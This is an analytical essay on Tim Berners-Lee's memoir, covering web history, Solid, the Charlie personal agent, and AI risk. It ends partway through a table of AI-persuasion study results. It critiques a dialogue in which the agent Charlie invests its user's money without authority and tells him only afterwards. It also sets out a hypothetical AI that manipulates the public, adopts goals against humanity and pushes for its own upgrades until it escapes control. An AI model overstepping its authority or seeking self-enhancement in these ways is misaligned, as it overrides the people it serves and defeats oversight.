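# Tim Berners-Lee's "This Is for Everyone" and its arguments about AI

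## The book's account of a free web and how platforms came to control it

*This Is for Everyone* is a memoir by Tim Berners-Lee, the British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that runs on the internet (the older network connecting computers). He wrote it with the journalist Stephen Witt. Macmillan lists the British publication date as 9 September 2025 and the length as 400 pages. Farrar, Straus and Giroux published the American edition the same year and added a subtitle, *The Unfinished Story of the World Wide Web*. The main title comes from the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics, where Berners-Lee typed the four words on an old NeXT computer and they lit up around the stadium.

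The book begins as a life story, widens into a history of the web and ends with proposals for repairing it. Macmillan advertises it as "a bold manifesto", and Publishers Weekly's review calls it a "memoir-cum-manifesto". East Carolina University's library catalogue lists eighteen chapters after the prologue (Berners-Lee and Witt, 2025). Two have titles that plainly concern AI, "Machine learning" (chapter 12) and "Intelligent machines" (chapter 16). Chapter 17, "Attention vs. intention", is named after the book's main economic contrast. AI comes only after eleven chapters on other subjects, and the order matters because Berners-Lee judges AI largely by what happened to the web.

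### One web, free of charge

Berners-Lee first worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1980, and returned four years later for a full-time job. The laboratory's records were "a mess," he writes in a passage quoted in Julian Lucas's *New Yorker* profile, which also appears on Portside as *Tim Berners-Lee Invented the World Wide Web*. Instructions for running the accelerators might be in French in a private directory on the mainframe, while notes on calibrating the sensors were in English on a floppy disk in a locked cabinet.

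His remedy joined the internet to hypertext, a way of organising documents through links instead of folders. Hypertext was an old idea, but Shears (2025) notes in *Tim Berners-Lee* that existing systems linked documents on the same computer. Berners-Lee wanted a link to reach a document on any computer in the world. He proposed this in 1989, and a supervisor wrote "vague but exciting" on the proposal. He began building it in October 1990, in three parts. A URL is a page's address. HTML is the language in which people write pages, and it lets an author attach a URL to a word. HTTP is the set of rules computers use to request pages from each other. When a reader clicks on a linked word, the browser takes the URL behind it, sends an HTTP request to the computer at that address and displays the HTML that comes back. The first page went online on 6 August 1991. Shears, who was a student at the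 time, recalls that people at CERN started using the web properly only when the laboratory's phone book appeared on it.

In *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (2025), a Guardian article that accompanied the book, Berners-Lee explained his decision. He reasoned that if people could put anything on the web, it would eventually have everything on it. For that to happen, everyone had to be able to use it and want to. That was already a lot to ask, and he could not also ask them to pay for each search or upload. This argument is more about adoption than fairness. It depends on each new user making the web more useful to all the others, and Facebook later grew through the same mechanism.

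Gopher, a rival system that programmers at the University of Minnesota created in 1991, is the closest thing to a test of the argument. It also fetched documents over the internet, through menus. According to the Computer History Museum, it was growing faster than the web in the early 1990s. In 1993 the university announced licence fees for commercial users, which many users took as a betrayal. Minnesota Computing History's *Gopher Protocol* quotes the programmer Robert Alberti as saying that licensing "socially killed gopher". Berners-Lee took much the same view in his first book, *Weaving the Web* (1999).

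Gopher's fee coincided with other changes that favoured the web. Gopher's designers had favoured text because pictures loaded slowly, but by 1994 faster modems had made this a disadvantage. Mosaic, the graphical browser that made the web attractive to newcomers, came out in 1993. Web browsers could also read Gopher pages, so people could switch without losing access to them. Because these changes all happened within about two years, the episode is good evidence that a fee could drive people away, but much weaker evidence that the fee decided which system won.

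CERN instead put the web's basic software into the public domain on 30 April 1993, giving up all intellectual property rights and letting anyone use, copy, change or distribute the code. Lucas counts about fifty web servers in January of that year. By late 1993, according to CERN, there were more than 500, and the web carried 1% of internet traffic. Berners-Lee had to persuade his managers to release the software, but CERN was already used to sharing its work openly. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the organisation's founding Convention of 1953, which requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

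Within about a year of the release, CERN's staff noticed that nobody could stop a company from turning the public-domain code into a proprietary product, because nobody owned it. CERN's *Licensing the Web* recounts that in November 1994 François Flückiger's team kept the copyright on the next version of the server software and granted everyone a free and permanent licence to use and modify it. That licence still let people release their own versions on other terms. Software licences of this kind also did not govern what a company did with the information it collected from visitors to its website, and Berners-Lee now sees much of the damage there.

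In October 1994 Berners-Lee set up a standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), to keep the web from splitting into incompatible versions. Its first home was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Companies and others in the consortium agree the web's technical standards by consensus. Lucas reports that Berners-Lee presents it in the book as an alternative to "Balkanization and competing technical fiefdoms". Members later adopted a royalty-free patent policy so that people could build on W3C standards without paying fees to the companies whose patents those standards use.

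In The Verge's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web*, a November 2025 interview from the podcast Decoder, Berners-Lee explained how he had won the companies over. He told them that one web would grow exponentially, that many little webs would each die, and that a company that joined would have a share of something huge. Nilay Patel, the host, asked whether he could get today's AI companies into a room and make the same case. "It's really hard," Berners-Lee replied. "I don't see it happening." He made the comparison again in a June 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, published as New Vision's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web*, saying that AI has nothing like W3C and that its pioneers miss the benefits of collaboration as a result.

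### What he thinks went wrong

Lucas reports that Berners-Lee still regrets his own decision to tie web addresses to the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names such as newyorker.com, because it turned names into assets for speculators. He also faults companies that led people off the web. A song bought through iTunes or a magazine read in its publisher's own app is not part of the web of links, a problem he warned about in *Scientific American* well before the memoir. On Decoder he said that the BBC and *The New York Times* keep urging him to use their apps because an app gives them more control and lets them track him better.

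Berners-Lee's most serious accusations concern personal data and the feeds that platforms build with it. A platform is a service, such as Facebook or YouTube, that brings groups of users together and sets the terms on which they deal. In The Guardian, he accuses a handful of large platforms of harvesting private data and sharing it with commercial brokers or even repressive governments. The book describes the business model on page 238: "Users are the product, and the customer is an advertiser". *This is for everyone* (2026), a summary with the same title as the book, quotes this line and puts advertising at 98% of Facebook's income.

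Berners-Lee calls this the attention economy, where businesses hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers. A platform that makes money this way earns more the longer people stay, so it has a reason to tune its feed to whatever keeps them there, and grievance does that well. He writes that the attention economy "thrives on grievance narratives, including many absurd ones" (p. 345, quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2025). He wants to replace it with an intention economy, in which businesses make money by helping people do what they set out to do.

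These complaints mix commerce, concentration and manipulation, and the evidence for them is uneven. Berners-Lee has little objection to commerce itself. "I've never been against the commercialization of the web," he told The Verge, adding that advertising had been an important part of it. He objects to people having to exchange personal data for a service when that data then goes to buyers they never chose. The line about users being the product is broader, since it applies to any site that depends on advertising, including the independent ones he wants to save.

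Berners-Lee has a strong case that a few companies dominate the web, but he overstates it. He named Chrome as the dominant browser and Google as the dominant search engine, and a US federal judge had already ruled against Google in a monopoly case in 2024. But he also said that there is "basically one social network", even though the same conversation covered at length how TikTok and YouTube have quite different effects on their users.

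Manipulation matters most to Berners-Lee's argument, but his evidence for it is the weakest. The Guardian article asserts that algorithms are addictive by design and harm teenagers' mental health, without citing a study. The book quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who holds that when an algorithm recommends a hateful conspiracy theory, the people who designed and released the algorithm are at fault. This view assigns responsibility for the harm but doesn't measure it. On Decoder, Berners-Lee drew on his own habits: he can stop scrolling on YouTube, and he supposes that he couldn't on TikTok, which he does not use. The anecdote is half hypothetical, but it is interesting because YouTube also depends on advertising and belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. If YouTube really is easier to stop using, then advertising and size are not enough to make a feed compulsive, and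 the people who design feeds have some choice about how compulsive they are.

### A design issue, or the economics of networks

The book relies on that choice. According to Lucas, Berners-Lee argues that the web's lack of compassion is "a design issue" that people can fix. Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", gives a less hopeful account in *The Age of Extraction* (2025).

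Wu starts with the benefit of platforms, which make it easier for buyers and sellers to trade. Buyers and sellers attract each other, so each new user makes the platform more valuable to the rest, which economists call a network effect. As this effect grows, it gets harder to leave, because anyone who does loses access to everyone who stayed. The owner can then raise fees, add advertising and collect more data without losing many people. Wu calls this reliance on users' inertia "a long slow bet on laziness", as quoted in The American Prospect. Platforms also buy rivals that might have given users an alternative. By Wu's count, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and Amazon together bought more than a thousand firms between 2007 and 2018. He dates the arrival of platform power to 2012 and 2013, around the time Berners-Lee typed his message in the Olympic stadium.

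Much of the harm Wu describes falls on people whom arguments about feeds leave out. Washington Monthly (2025) summarizes his thesis as being about smaller businesses that depend on Google and Amazon as essential infrastructure and pay ever more for it. Even if Amazon's designers made every page calm and honest, its merchants would still have nowhere else to go.

Berners-Lee concedes much of this when pressed. "When you have a market and a network, then you end up with monopolies," he said on Decoder, and he did not expect market forces alone to give people control of their data through services that work together. He mentioned Harari's suggestion that regulation should require such interoperability. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "a design issue" if the phrase refers to how a feed ranks posts. It makes more sense if design includes the formats and rules that decide whether people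 can take their data and contacts elsewhere. Platforms deliberately made their systems incompatible, which is much of the reason leaving is hard. Solid, the data standard he began at MIT, is meant to address that incompatibility.

Wu's account still explains why a platform would or would not agree to common standards, which the design argument leaves out. The companies that joined W3C in the 1990s wanted a share of a market that barely existed, and common standards helped create it. If a platform that already controls its market adopted common standards, its customers could leave more easily.

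### The Semantic Web and what AI did instead

Berners-Lee had a second large plan for the web, the Semantic Web, and its fate shapes how he thinks about AI. HTML tells a browser how to lay out a page but contains little information about what the words mean. A person can tell that "8 p.m." on a band's website is when a concert starts, but a computer has only the characters. The Semantic Web, which he promoted from the late 1990s, was to add machine-readable labels that identified the event, its start time and its venue, and linked to the venue's own data. Programs could then combine facts from many sites. In *Weaving the Web* he predicted that intelligent "agents" would finally appear, and a 2001 article in *Scientific American* described a future in which they booked medical appointments. In 2009 he got a TED audience to chant "Raw data now!"

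The plan required a lot of work from database owners, who had to publish their data and label it carefully, while the people who used it to build something clever might be the ones to benefit. Berners-Lee also wanted to replace HTML with XHTML, a stricter language that machines could parse more easily, while many developers wanted better interactive applications. In 2004 a group of browser developers lost a vote on this at W3C and set up a rival standards body. Their version, HTML5, prevailed, and Berners-Lee eventually backed a reconciliation.

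Parts of the Semantic Web did take hold. Scientists use it for data on proteins and brain scans, and many site owners label their pages with a shared vocabulary called Schema.org so that search engines can interpret them. Berners-Lee told The Verge that what had been missing was a tool to extract structured data from ordinary pages, and said, "Now AI will do that." He expects AI systems to then exchange that data in structured form because that is the efficient way.

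*W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a paper by W3C's head of technical strategy, Philippe Le Hegaret (2026), offers some support for this. It observes that ordinary HTML serves AI agents badly because it is bulky and causes extraction errors, and that agents currently prefer lightly formatted text and structured data. The formats it lists, such as JSON and CSV, fall well short of the linked data with shared labels that Berners-Lee had in mind. For example, a CSV file can have a column headed "start" with no indication of what starts.

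Berners-Lee had asked owners for their data, and they could refuse. Patel suggested to him that AI companies, by contrast, "are in the business of extraction" and take what they need on terms the owners never accepted, and asked whether he saw the unfairness. Berners-Lee answered the technical part of the question at length but did not address the unfairness. He has been firmer about personal data, where he wants people to decide who uses it. But newspaper archives and hobbyist databases are also the work of people who might have refused if asked.

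### AI and the money behind websites

He does worry that extraction reduces the income of the sites that supply the data. Many of them depend on advertising, which pays only if people visit. If people ask an AI system their questions and never follow the links, he said on Decoder, "we lose that flow of ad revenue. That whole model crumbles." Others who care about the open web disagree about where AI is taking it. In March 2026, within a few days of each other, Dash (2026) warned in *Endgame for the Open Web* that openness as people have known it may be nearly over, and Mike Masnick argued the opposite in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026).

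Le Hegaret's paper, finished on 20 October 2026, collects the most recent traffic figures. He cautions that the figures come from vendors measuring their own networks, each covering different traffic, and that Asia-Pacific use is underrepresented. Vendors that sell bot protection also have an incentive to report high figures.

| Measure | Figure | Network or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic that no human started, 2026 | more than half, for the first time | Cloudflare |
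| Growth in daily requests from AI agents, year to September 2026 | more than 1,700% | Cloudflare |
| AI's share of all requests, June 2026 | 1.7%, up 82% in a year | DataDome |
| Share of agent visits that reach checkout or payment pages, June 2026 | 2.3% | HUMAN Security |
| Loss of human visitors in under a year | up to 40% | some heavily crawled categories of site |
| Google's share of referral traffic | about 88% | network not specified |

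The top row covers every kind of automated visit, not just AI, and DataDome's figure suggests that AI is still a small part of the total on at least one large network. The loss of up to 40% of human visitors is the worst case among categories that AI companies crawl heavily, not the typical result, and the paper does not show how much of the loss AI caused. Still, a publisher that lost two-fifths of its readers in a year would be in serious trouble, and Google's 88% means that most sites have no other large source of visitors. The crumbling that Berners-Lee fears has started in places but has not yet happened to the web as a whole.

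Le Hegaret describes the problem as a broken bargain. Sites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent visitors back, and AI systems have no systematic way of doing the same. The web remains useful as infrastructure, however. Every major AI platform now offers a browser or a way to operate one, although a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass web pages and connect to services directly. Agents therefore still visit web pages, but they are not an audience for the advertising there.

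One substitute is to charge for the page. Berners-Lee pointed out on Decoder that HTTP already includes a "payment required" code and that W3C has run projects on micropayments, very small payments for single items, on and off for decades. In such a scheme, a crawler would request a page, receive the code and a price, pay a fraction of a penny and get the text. This differs from the 1993 argument that nobody could ask users to pay for each search, although a site could charge an AI company's crawler without charging human readers. Berners-Lee thought engineers could certainly design a system that lets owners set rules for their data, "whether or not you get anybody using it".

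For now the pressure on AI companies comes mostly from Cloudflare, which protects roughly a fifth of all websites from automated attacks. In July 2025 it introduced tools that block AI crawlers from sites whose owners have not given permission. Patel asked whether one company should have that much power over access to the web. Berners-Lee called it "a strange twist" and said he did not think a centralised provider at any level was good for the web.

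## Personal AI agents and control of one's own data

Cloudflare's tools let website owners block AI crawlers. Berners-Lee wants people to have similar power over data about themselves, mainly so that they can use it. He predicts in *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, a piece for his publisher's website, that the true revolution in AI will come from personal agents rather than the big models that make headlines. An AI agent acts for someone as well as answering questions. He calls his imagined agent Charlie, and his company, Inrupt, is developing a product with the same name.

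He makes the case for Charlie in that piece, in a dialogue from 2017 and in several interviews. Put together, it runs like this:

1. An agent helps more when it can combine more of a person's data.
2. People will share that much data only with an agent they trust.
3. They can trust an agent only if it works for them and they control the data.
4. Solid, his data standard, gives them that control.

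His usual example of combining data is buying running shoes. In Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it* (2026), he explains that an ordinary chatbot has no information about the buyer, while Charlie has data showing that she is training for a half marathon, how far she runs each week and whether she runs on roads or trails. He also expects a loop in which good advice earns trust, trust brings in more data, and more data improves the advice. But this loop works just as well for an agent that gives good advice and secretly serves somebody else, so a lot depends on the third step.

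Such agents are central to the intention economy, in which technology would serve people's own goals. A runner would tell Charlie that she wanted shoes, and a shop would sell her a pair without having tracked her online. But a stated intention is worth more to a seller than a click, and an agent that took commission from one shoe brand could use hers to steer her toward that brand.

Berners-Lee is less precise about whose data it is. At an event in January 2026 he complained that big tech firms hold people's data and said "It should be our data", according to an attendee's notes, *Mark Scott in Conversation with Sir Tim Berners-Lee* (2026). He seems to be asking for ownership, though Nextgov points out that people may technically own data that sits inside a company's systems. Access means being able to read the data or take a copy. Someone who downloads their history from a social network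 has access, but the network keeps its own copy and continues to use it. Control means deciding who may use the data and for what. Berners-Lee asks for this when he writes of "ultimate control" and data sovereignty. Control is harder to settle when data concerns two people, because the sender and recipient of a message may disagree about showing it to an AI and cannot both have their way.

### What Charlie does for Bob

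In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagines Bob, who is fed up with assistants like Siri and Alexa because they all seem to work for other people. When Bob asks his own assistant, Charlie, for the second time whom Charlie works for, the answer is "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." Charlie reports that offers came in overnight for Bob's art, but none made sense after fees. Charlie has also invested "a little" in a start-up, mainly to give Bob something else in common with his mother-in-law, and has made up a recipe for a dish Bob liked at an Indian café because vegan relatives are coming on Saturday.

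Oddly, Charlie asks for Bob's approval before buying groceries at a 12% saving, but tells him about the investment in the start-up only afterwards. Perhaps Bob had set aside money for it, although the dialogue doesn't mention any. A human agent who invested a client's money without authority would be in trouble even if the investment pleased the mother-in-law, and a stake in a start-up is hard to sell. Bob may still control who sees his data, but he had no say in how Charlie used it.

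*Here's Charlie!* (Wright, 2024), a prototype presented at Oxford, offers a partial remedy. Wright's agent consults its user only when it lacks the context or confidence to continue alone, and the design allows for rules such as a daily spending limit. A limit would have capped the investment, but the confidence test might not have stopped it, because Charlie seems confident about the mother-in-law. Inrupt's chief executive, Bruce (2025), leans towards more independence, writing in *Why Agentic Wallets™?* that people would trust Charlie to "autonomously make decisions, initiate actions and follow through".

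The chef might object to how Charlie got the recipe. He had never published the dish, so Charlie read his dozen books "as a training set", worked out how he would probably cook it and adjusted the result to Bob's taste. Few people would mind if a keen home cook did this for one dinner, but if everybody had a Charlie, no café could keep a recipe secret, and the chef's own books would have revealed his. Berners-Lee does not treat this as a problem in the dialogue. The phrase "works for you" covers Charlie's obligations to Bob but not to anyone else, much as Berners-Lee's answer to Patel left out the websites that AI companies take data from.

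### The comparison with a doctor or lawyer

Berners-Lee compares the loyalty he wants from a personal AI to that of a professional. In a podcast interview reported in Fortune (Taylor, 2023), he said Charlie would legally "work for" its user, as an agent or a lawyer does. At the January 2026 event he asked for an AI "that works for me, the way my doctor works for me".

Patients are protected by law as well as by a doctor's good nature. Doctors and lawyers owe duties of confidentiality and competence, and they need a licence that a regulator can take away. Someone harmed by their negligence can sue. Lawyers generally cannot act for two clients whose interests conflict, and in many countries a court cannot normally force them to reveal the advice they gave. Lawyers also have duties to people who aren't their clients, so they may not lie to a court even if a client wants them to.

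Confidentiality carries over to an AI best, because software can enforce part of it, although a court might still demand the records. Licensing is harder to apply. A regulator could test an AI's medical advice, but Charlie is supposed to handle everything from vegan curry to start-up investments, and no human professional has a licence for all that. Charlie has no money or legal standing, so liability would have to fall on a company. In a 2024 case that Wright cites, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. In Charlie's case, at least three parties could be liable: the organisation that offered Charlie to its customers, the company whose model wrote the answer, and Inrupt. Charlie uses the word "legally" in its promise to Bob, but the dialogue doesn't identify the laws needed to support it.

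Deb Roy, a media scientist at MIT, raised the same difficulty in a conversation that Lucas describes in his profile on Portside. Roy said that language models are not accountable and asked, "If they steer you wrong, whose fault is it?" He added that caring and pretending to care are different. Berners-Lee replied only to the remark about caring, saying that if something can pretend to care, "it's fundamentally the same operation". That may be true, but a patient harmed by bad advice needs someone to be answerable for it, even if the advice was kindly given.

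The product departs furthest from the comparison on conflicts of interest. Inrupt plans to supply Charlie through banks, telecoms companies and retailers. Bruce (2026), in *Charlie*, asks whom the agent works for and answers, "Both the bank and the consumer." Much of the time this would be harmless, but a conflict could arise if a customer asked Charlie whether to move her mortgage to a rival bank. Her own bank would manage the vault that holds her data, and Bruce promises banks "a new high-engagement consumer channel". That promise is also in tension with the product's aim of replacing the attention economy.

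### How Solid and Charlie handle a request

Solid separates data from apps. A person keeps her data in a data wallet, or Pod, which is a personal online store on a server. Social networks and shopping sites, to use Fortune's (2020) examples, would then have to request it from her. If a running app requests her heart rate, she grants or refuses permission for that particular information. The server checks the app's request against her rules and sends only what they allow. She can withdraw permission at any time, and she can let a second app use the same records, so she can change apps without starting again.

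Withdrawing permission blocks an app's future requests for data but does not delete what the app has already copied. In Wright's prototype, for example, a user called Jun asks her agent to arrange a meeting with Nigel, and the agent asks her permission before sharing her calendar with Nigel's agent. The permission system controlled who could read the calendar but did not require Nigel's agent to agree to any terms about how it used the data. Wright was moving to a system that adds such terms, though somebody would still have to enforce them. Solid by itself therefore gives people much less control over how their data is used than over who can access it.

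Charlie sits between the data wallet and a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce and respond to language. According to Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026), Charlie first finds the data relevant to the user's question. It then removes details that identify the user and makes the rest less exact, while keeping it accurate enough for a useful answer. Bruce's article also describes a consent step before anything leaves the vault. The outside model receives the question and the altered data, then sends back an answer. In the June 2026 AFP interview in New Vision, Berners-Lee said that Charlie "decides which information to send" and will "tweak it" if it is personal.

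Lucas saw a prototype on Bruce's phone in 2025. Without Charlie, the app passed questions straight to Anthropic's model Claude, which suggested Kyoto or Tuscany for an autumn trip. Bruce then gave Charlie the data wallet of "Zoe", a fictional user who lives in Seattle, loves nature photography and works in tech, where salaries are falling. Charlie picked out the relevant facts and sent them to Claude with the question. Claude then suggested Olympic National Park, in Zoe's own state, where her Marriott points would cover the hotel.

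That is a better answer, but Zoe could have got something like it by typing one sentence about her camera, her budget and her hotel points. The demonstration is good evidence that Charlie saves typing. A harder test would be a question whose answer depends on a fact Zoe would never have thought to mention. Lucas thought building "a chatbot that helps you pick sneakers" was a comedown for the inventor of the web.

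### Release and adoption

After the Web Summit conference in 2025, Inrupt said of its assistant Charlie, "It's here now". In June 2026 it ended its account of the SXSW festival with "Charlie is coming", while AFP reported that the company was still working to create the assistant. On its product page, *Meet Charlie*, Inrupt promised that the technology would "soon be available" through organisations people already trust, and in July it was still inviting firms to become release partners. Inrupt appears not to have released Charlie to the public by early December 2026.

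Solid has been around longer. Inrupt released its first version for large organisations in November 2020, and Britain's National Health Service piloted Solid to give patients more control over their records. The BBC built a prototype that recommended programmes without keeping users' data. Eleni Sharp, who led the pilot, told Lucas that it never got out of testing. She explained that people say they want more control but don't really want to be "more hands-on".

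Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, went further and promised every citizen a Pod. Its government set up a company, Athumi, which according to Inrupt built the Pods with Inrupt's server software. Citizens would choose which organisations could see their data and for how long, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi*. They would get their Pods through itsme, an existing identity app. Computable reported from the launch that Athumi hoped to sign up about 5,000 companies by the end of that year, which would mean a million transactions. When Lucas looked into it in 2025, about a thousand of the region's nearly seven million residents were actively using Solid. One feature let graduates send digital diplomas to employers. An official insisted that more projects were on the way.

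Newer reports conflict. The notes from January 2026, whose writer comes from Flanders, say in passing that the scheme "seems to have been discontinued", but give no source. Two months later, Nextgov reported that the Flemish government was still testing the approach. Neither account suggests that many more people have taken it up.

Lack of interest is only part of the explanation. In a survey by the Belgian research centre imec, half of Flemings expected to use a personal data vault in the future, the same share as a year earlier. But few apps support Pods so far, which gives people little reason to get one, and app makers in turn gain little by supporting Pods while hardly anyone has one. Kjetil Kjernsmo, a co-author of the standard and Inrupt's first employee, told Lucas that he had expected to build tools for developers, but the company concentrated on selling servers to corporate clients.

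Charlie could help by giving people a reason to have a Pod and by sparing them some of the work of controlling their data. *Design issues in the new year* (Zhao, 2025) reports from research at Oxford that users generally welcome this control but need support in exercising it. Someone who doesn't want to approve forty requests a week could teach an agent her preferences and let it answer for her. But her control would then depend on her trust in the agent, and control was supposed to be her reason for trusting it.

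### Objections and replies

People already give their data to assistants that fail Berners-Lee's test. ChatGPT remembers what users tell it, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced a personal finance feature, developed with the data company Plaid, that lets them connect their bank accounts. In September, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta had launched an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If people adopt Muse widely, a lot of combined personal data will go to a company that depends on advertising revenue. That would mean either that people trust Meta or that they will share their data with an agent they don't trust.

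Berners-Lee told Lucas that users are clamouring to take back their privacy, and Inrupt cites a Pew poll in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But many people use technologies they worry about. Inrupt makes a better argument about memory. It agrees with OpenAI that an assistant is much more useful when it remembers its user, but objects to one company holding that memory. SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026) promises a memory that users can take from one AI platform to another. This would make it easier to leave a company after trusting it too soon, which is a real benefit, though smaller than the one Berners-Lee claims.

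Charlie would still rely on the big companies' models. Lucas calls it "a mere intermediary" and asked Berners-Lee how it could stop AI from hollowing out the open web. Berners-Lee replied that people could check AI's false statements against structured data, which did not address the question. Inrupt says that users will be able to choose among models, which will run in a Trusted Execution Environment. Inrupt's *Agentic Wallets* describes this as a place where even the infrastructure provider cannot see the raw data. This would protect the data given to a model but would not prevent biased recommendations. If a model's maker had trained it to favour certain hotels, Zoe would still hear about those hotels, in terms tailored to her love of photography. Spadea, Carta, Dasgupta and their co-authors (2026) propose language models that work directly on a person's Pod. This would reduce the dependence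 on outside services, but someone would still have to train the models.

The disguise also has limits. In Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie "the most interesting thing in tech"* (2026), Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, describes a trade-off in which less accurate data gives the user more privacy but may produce a worse answer. This matters little for running shoes, since someone who runs 25 miles a week probably needs the same pair as someone who runs 28. But a slightly wrong number can ruin an answer about a drug dose or a tax return, so Charlie would have to send exact figures in some of the cases where people most want to hide them. Removing a name does not make someone anonymous either, because a company that receives a long series of facts that are each common, such as living in Seattle or collecting hotel points, may be able to narrow them down to one person.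 Berners-Lee told AFP that an AI tool "can't really use that to identify you", but Inrupt's announcements give no measurements to support this, and someone outside the company needs to test it.

Berners-Lee has a commercial interest in the remedy. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Inrupt, which advertises its wallet software as "Guided by the vision in Sir Tim's new book". He says he founded the company because it was "vital to the future of the web". But Solid is an open standard, so competitors can also sell Solid servers, and in October 2024 the Open Data Institute, a non-profit he also founded, took on stewardship of Solid. His interest is a reason to be cautious about the evidence, since nearly everything known about how well Charlie works comes from Inrupt, but it does not make his argument wrong.

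Thompson asked why people who distrust platforms should trust Inrupt instead. Bruce replied that they wouldn't need to, because Inrupt cannot see the data and a bank or similar institution would hold the vault. "You trust your bank," he said. "You have to — they've got your money." But Solid was supposed to free people from much the same need to trust someone. A customer whose bank held both her savings and her Pod would find it harder to leave, unless she could easily move the Pod to another host.

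## Machine intelligence, loss of control and a CERN for AI

Charlie is an obedient AI, but Berners-Lee doesn't expect all AI to be obedient. In the article for his publisher's website, he writes that machines will probably become conscious in time and that a powerful AI could get out of control. In response to that danger, he proposes an international institution like CERN, and he has described the proposal in three quite different ways.

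### Whether intelligence is what it appears to be

Berners-Lee thinks it makes no basic difference whether intelligence runs on computer chips or in a living brain. "My view is that any intelligence is what it appears to be," he writes. He credits the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing machines by conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Berners-Lee thinks today's large language models have effectively passed.

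In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had students and paid online participants play 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. But the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, it won only 36% of its games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23%.

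GPT-4.5 was presumably no more intelligent when it used slang. Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence of how well the model thinks. Mathematics provides better evidence of that. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject.

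Berners-Lee applies the same reasoning to consciousness. Years ago he told Google co-founder Larry Page that AI could mimic many functions of the brain but didn't seem to have a "stream of consciousness". He then wondered aloud whether consciousness was just another complex system, which might seem less mysterious once somebody had replicated it. He now guesses that engineers could wire up ChatGPT to present such a stream. If a machine could simulate consciousness perfectly, expressing what looked like joy and fear, he thinks whether it was "truly" conscious would become a philosophical question. He considers machine consciousness "not only possible but, in time, probable".

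The main objection is that behaviour may not show whether a machine feels anything. Performance is a reasonable measure of intelligence, since a program that proves hard theorems is good at proving theorems whatever happens inside it. But an actor can scream convincingly without being in pain. Language models are especially hard to judge by their words because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, and could produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything.

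Berners-Lee could reply that people judge each other by behaviour too, and that nobody has shown that silicon rules out feeling. But people also know that others have brains and bodies like their own, which is another reason to believe that others have feelings. He says the more important question is how humans choose to relate to a conscious machine. He sets aside the question of whether the machine can feel, but how humans relate to it partly depends on the answer, because switching off a machine that can suffer is different from switching off one that only writes about suffering.

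Berners-Lee's disagreement with Deb Roy in the profile on Portside, over whether pretending to care differs from caring, was partly about this. The two may well look the same in a single conversation, but the difference appears when caring requires sacrifice or when nobody is watching. A confidence trickster can be as attentive as a good friend until the money arrives. Berners-Lee would have a better case if the pretence held up in every situation, but nobody can check every situation. His argument for containing AI relies on this uncertainty, since there would be little need to contain an AI whose goals were always what they appeared to be.

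### How an AI might get out of control

Berners-Lee expects AI to take over routine work and displace some jobs, as the web did at travel agencies and newspapers, but he doesn't expect mass, permanent unemployment. He thinks AI will free people for work that needs creativity and compassion, but he wants safety nets for those who lose out, as well as changes to education.

Berners-Lee takes the existential risk from AI "very seriously", although he is not worried about sentient robots turning on their creators. He cites the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. Bengio has since become more hopeful. Goldman (2026) reported in January that Bengio said his new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

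Berners-Lee's own argument, in the publisher's article, has three steps:

1. An AI that runs a company's public relations could become persuasive enough to manipulate the public.
2. An AI that runs the whole company could choose goals that are against humanity's interests.
3. That AI could argue for upgrades to its own system until it was even more intelligent and out of control.

An AI could do harm without being conscious or malicious. An AI that got credit for favourable coverage might learn to do whatever produced it, and an AI chief executive could do a lot of harm just by pursuing profit without scruples. Berners-Lee presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

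Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI's powers of persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the three experiments on political opinion, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI shifted them.

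| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

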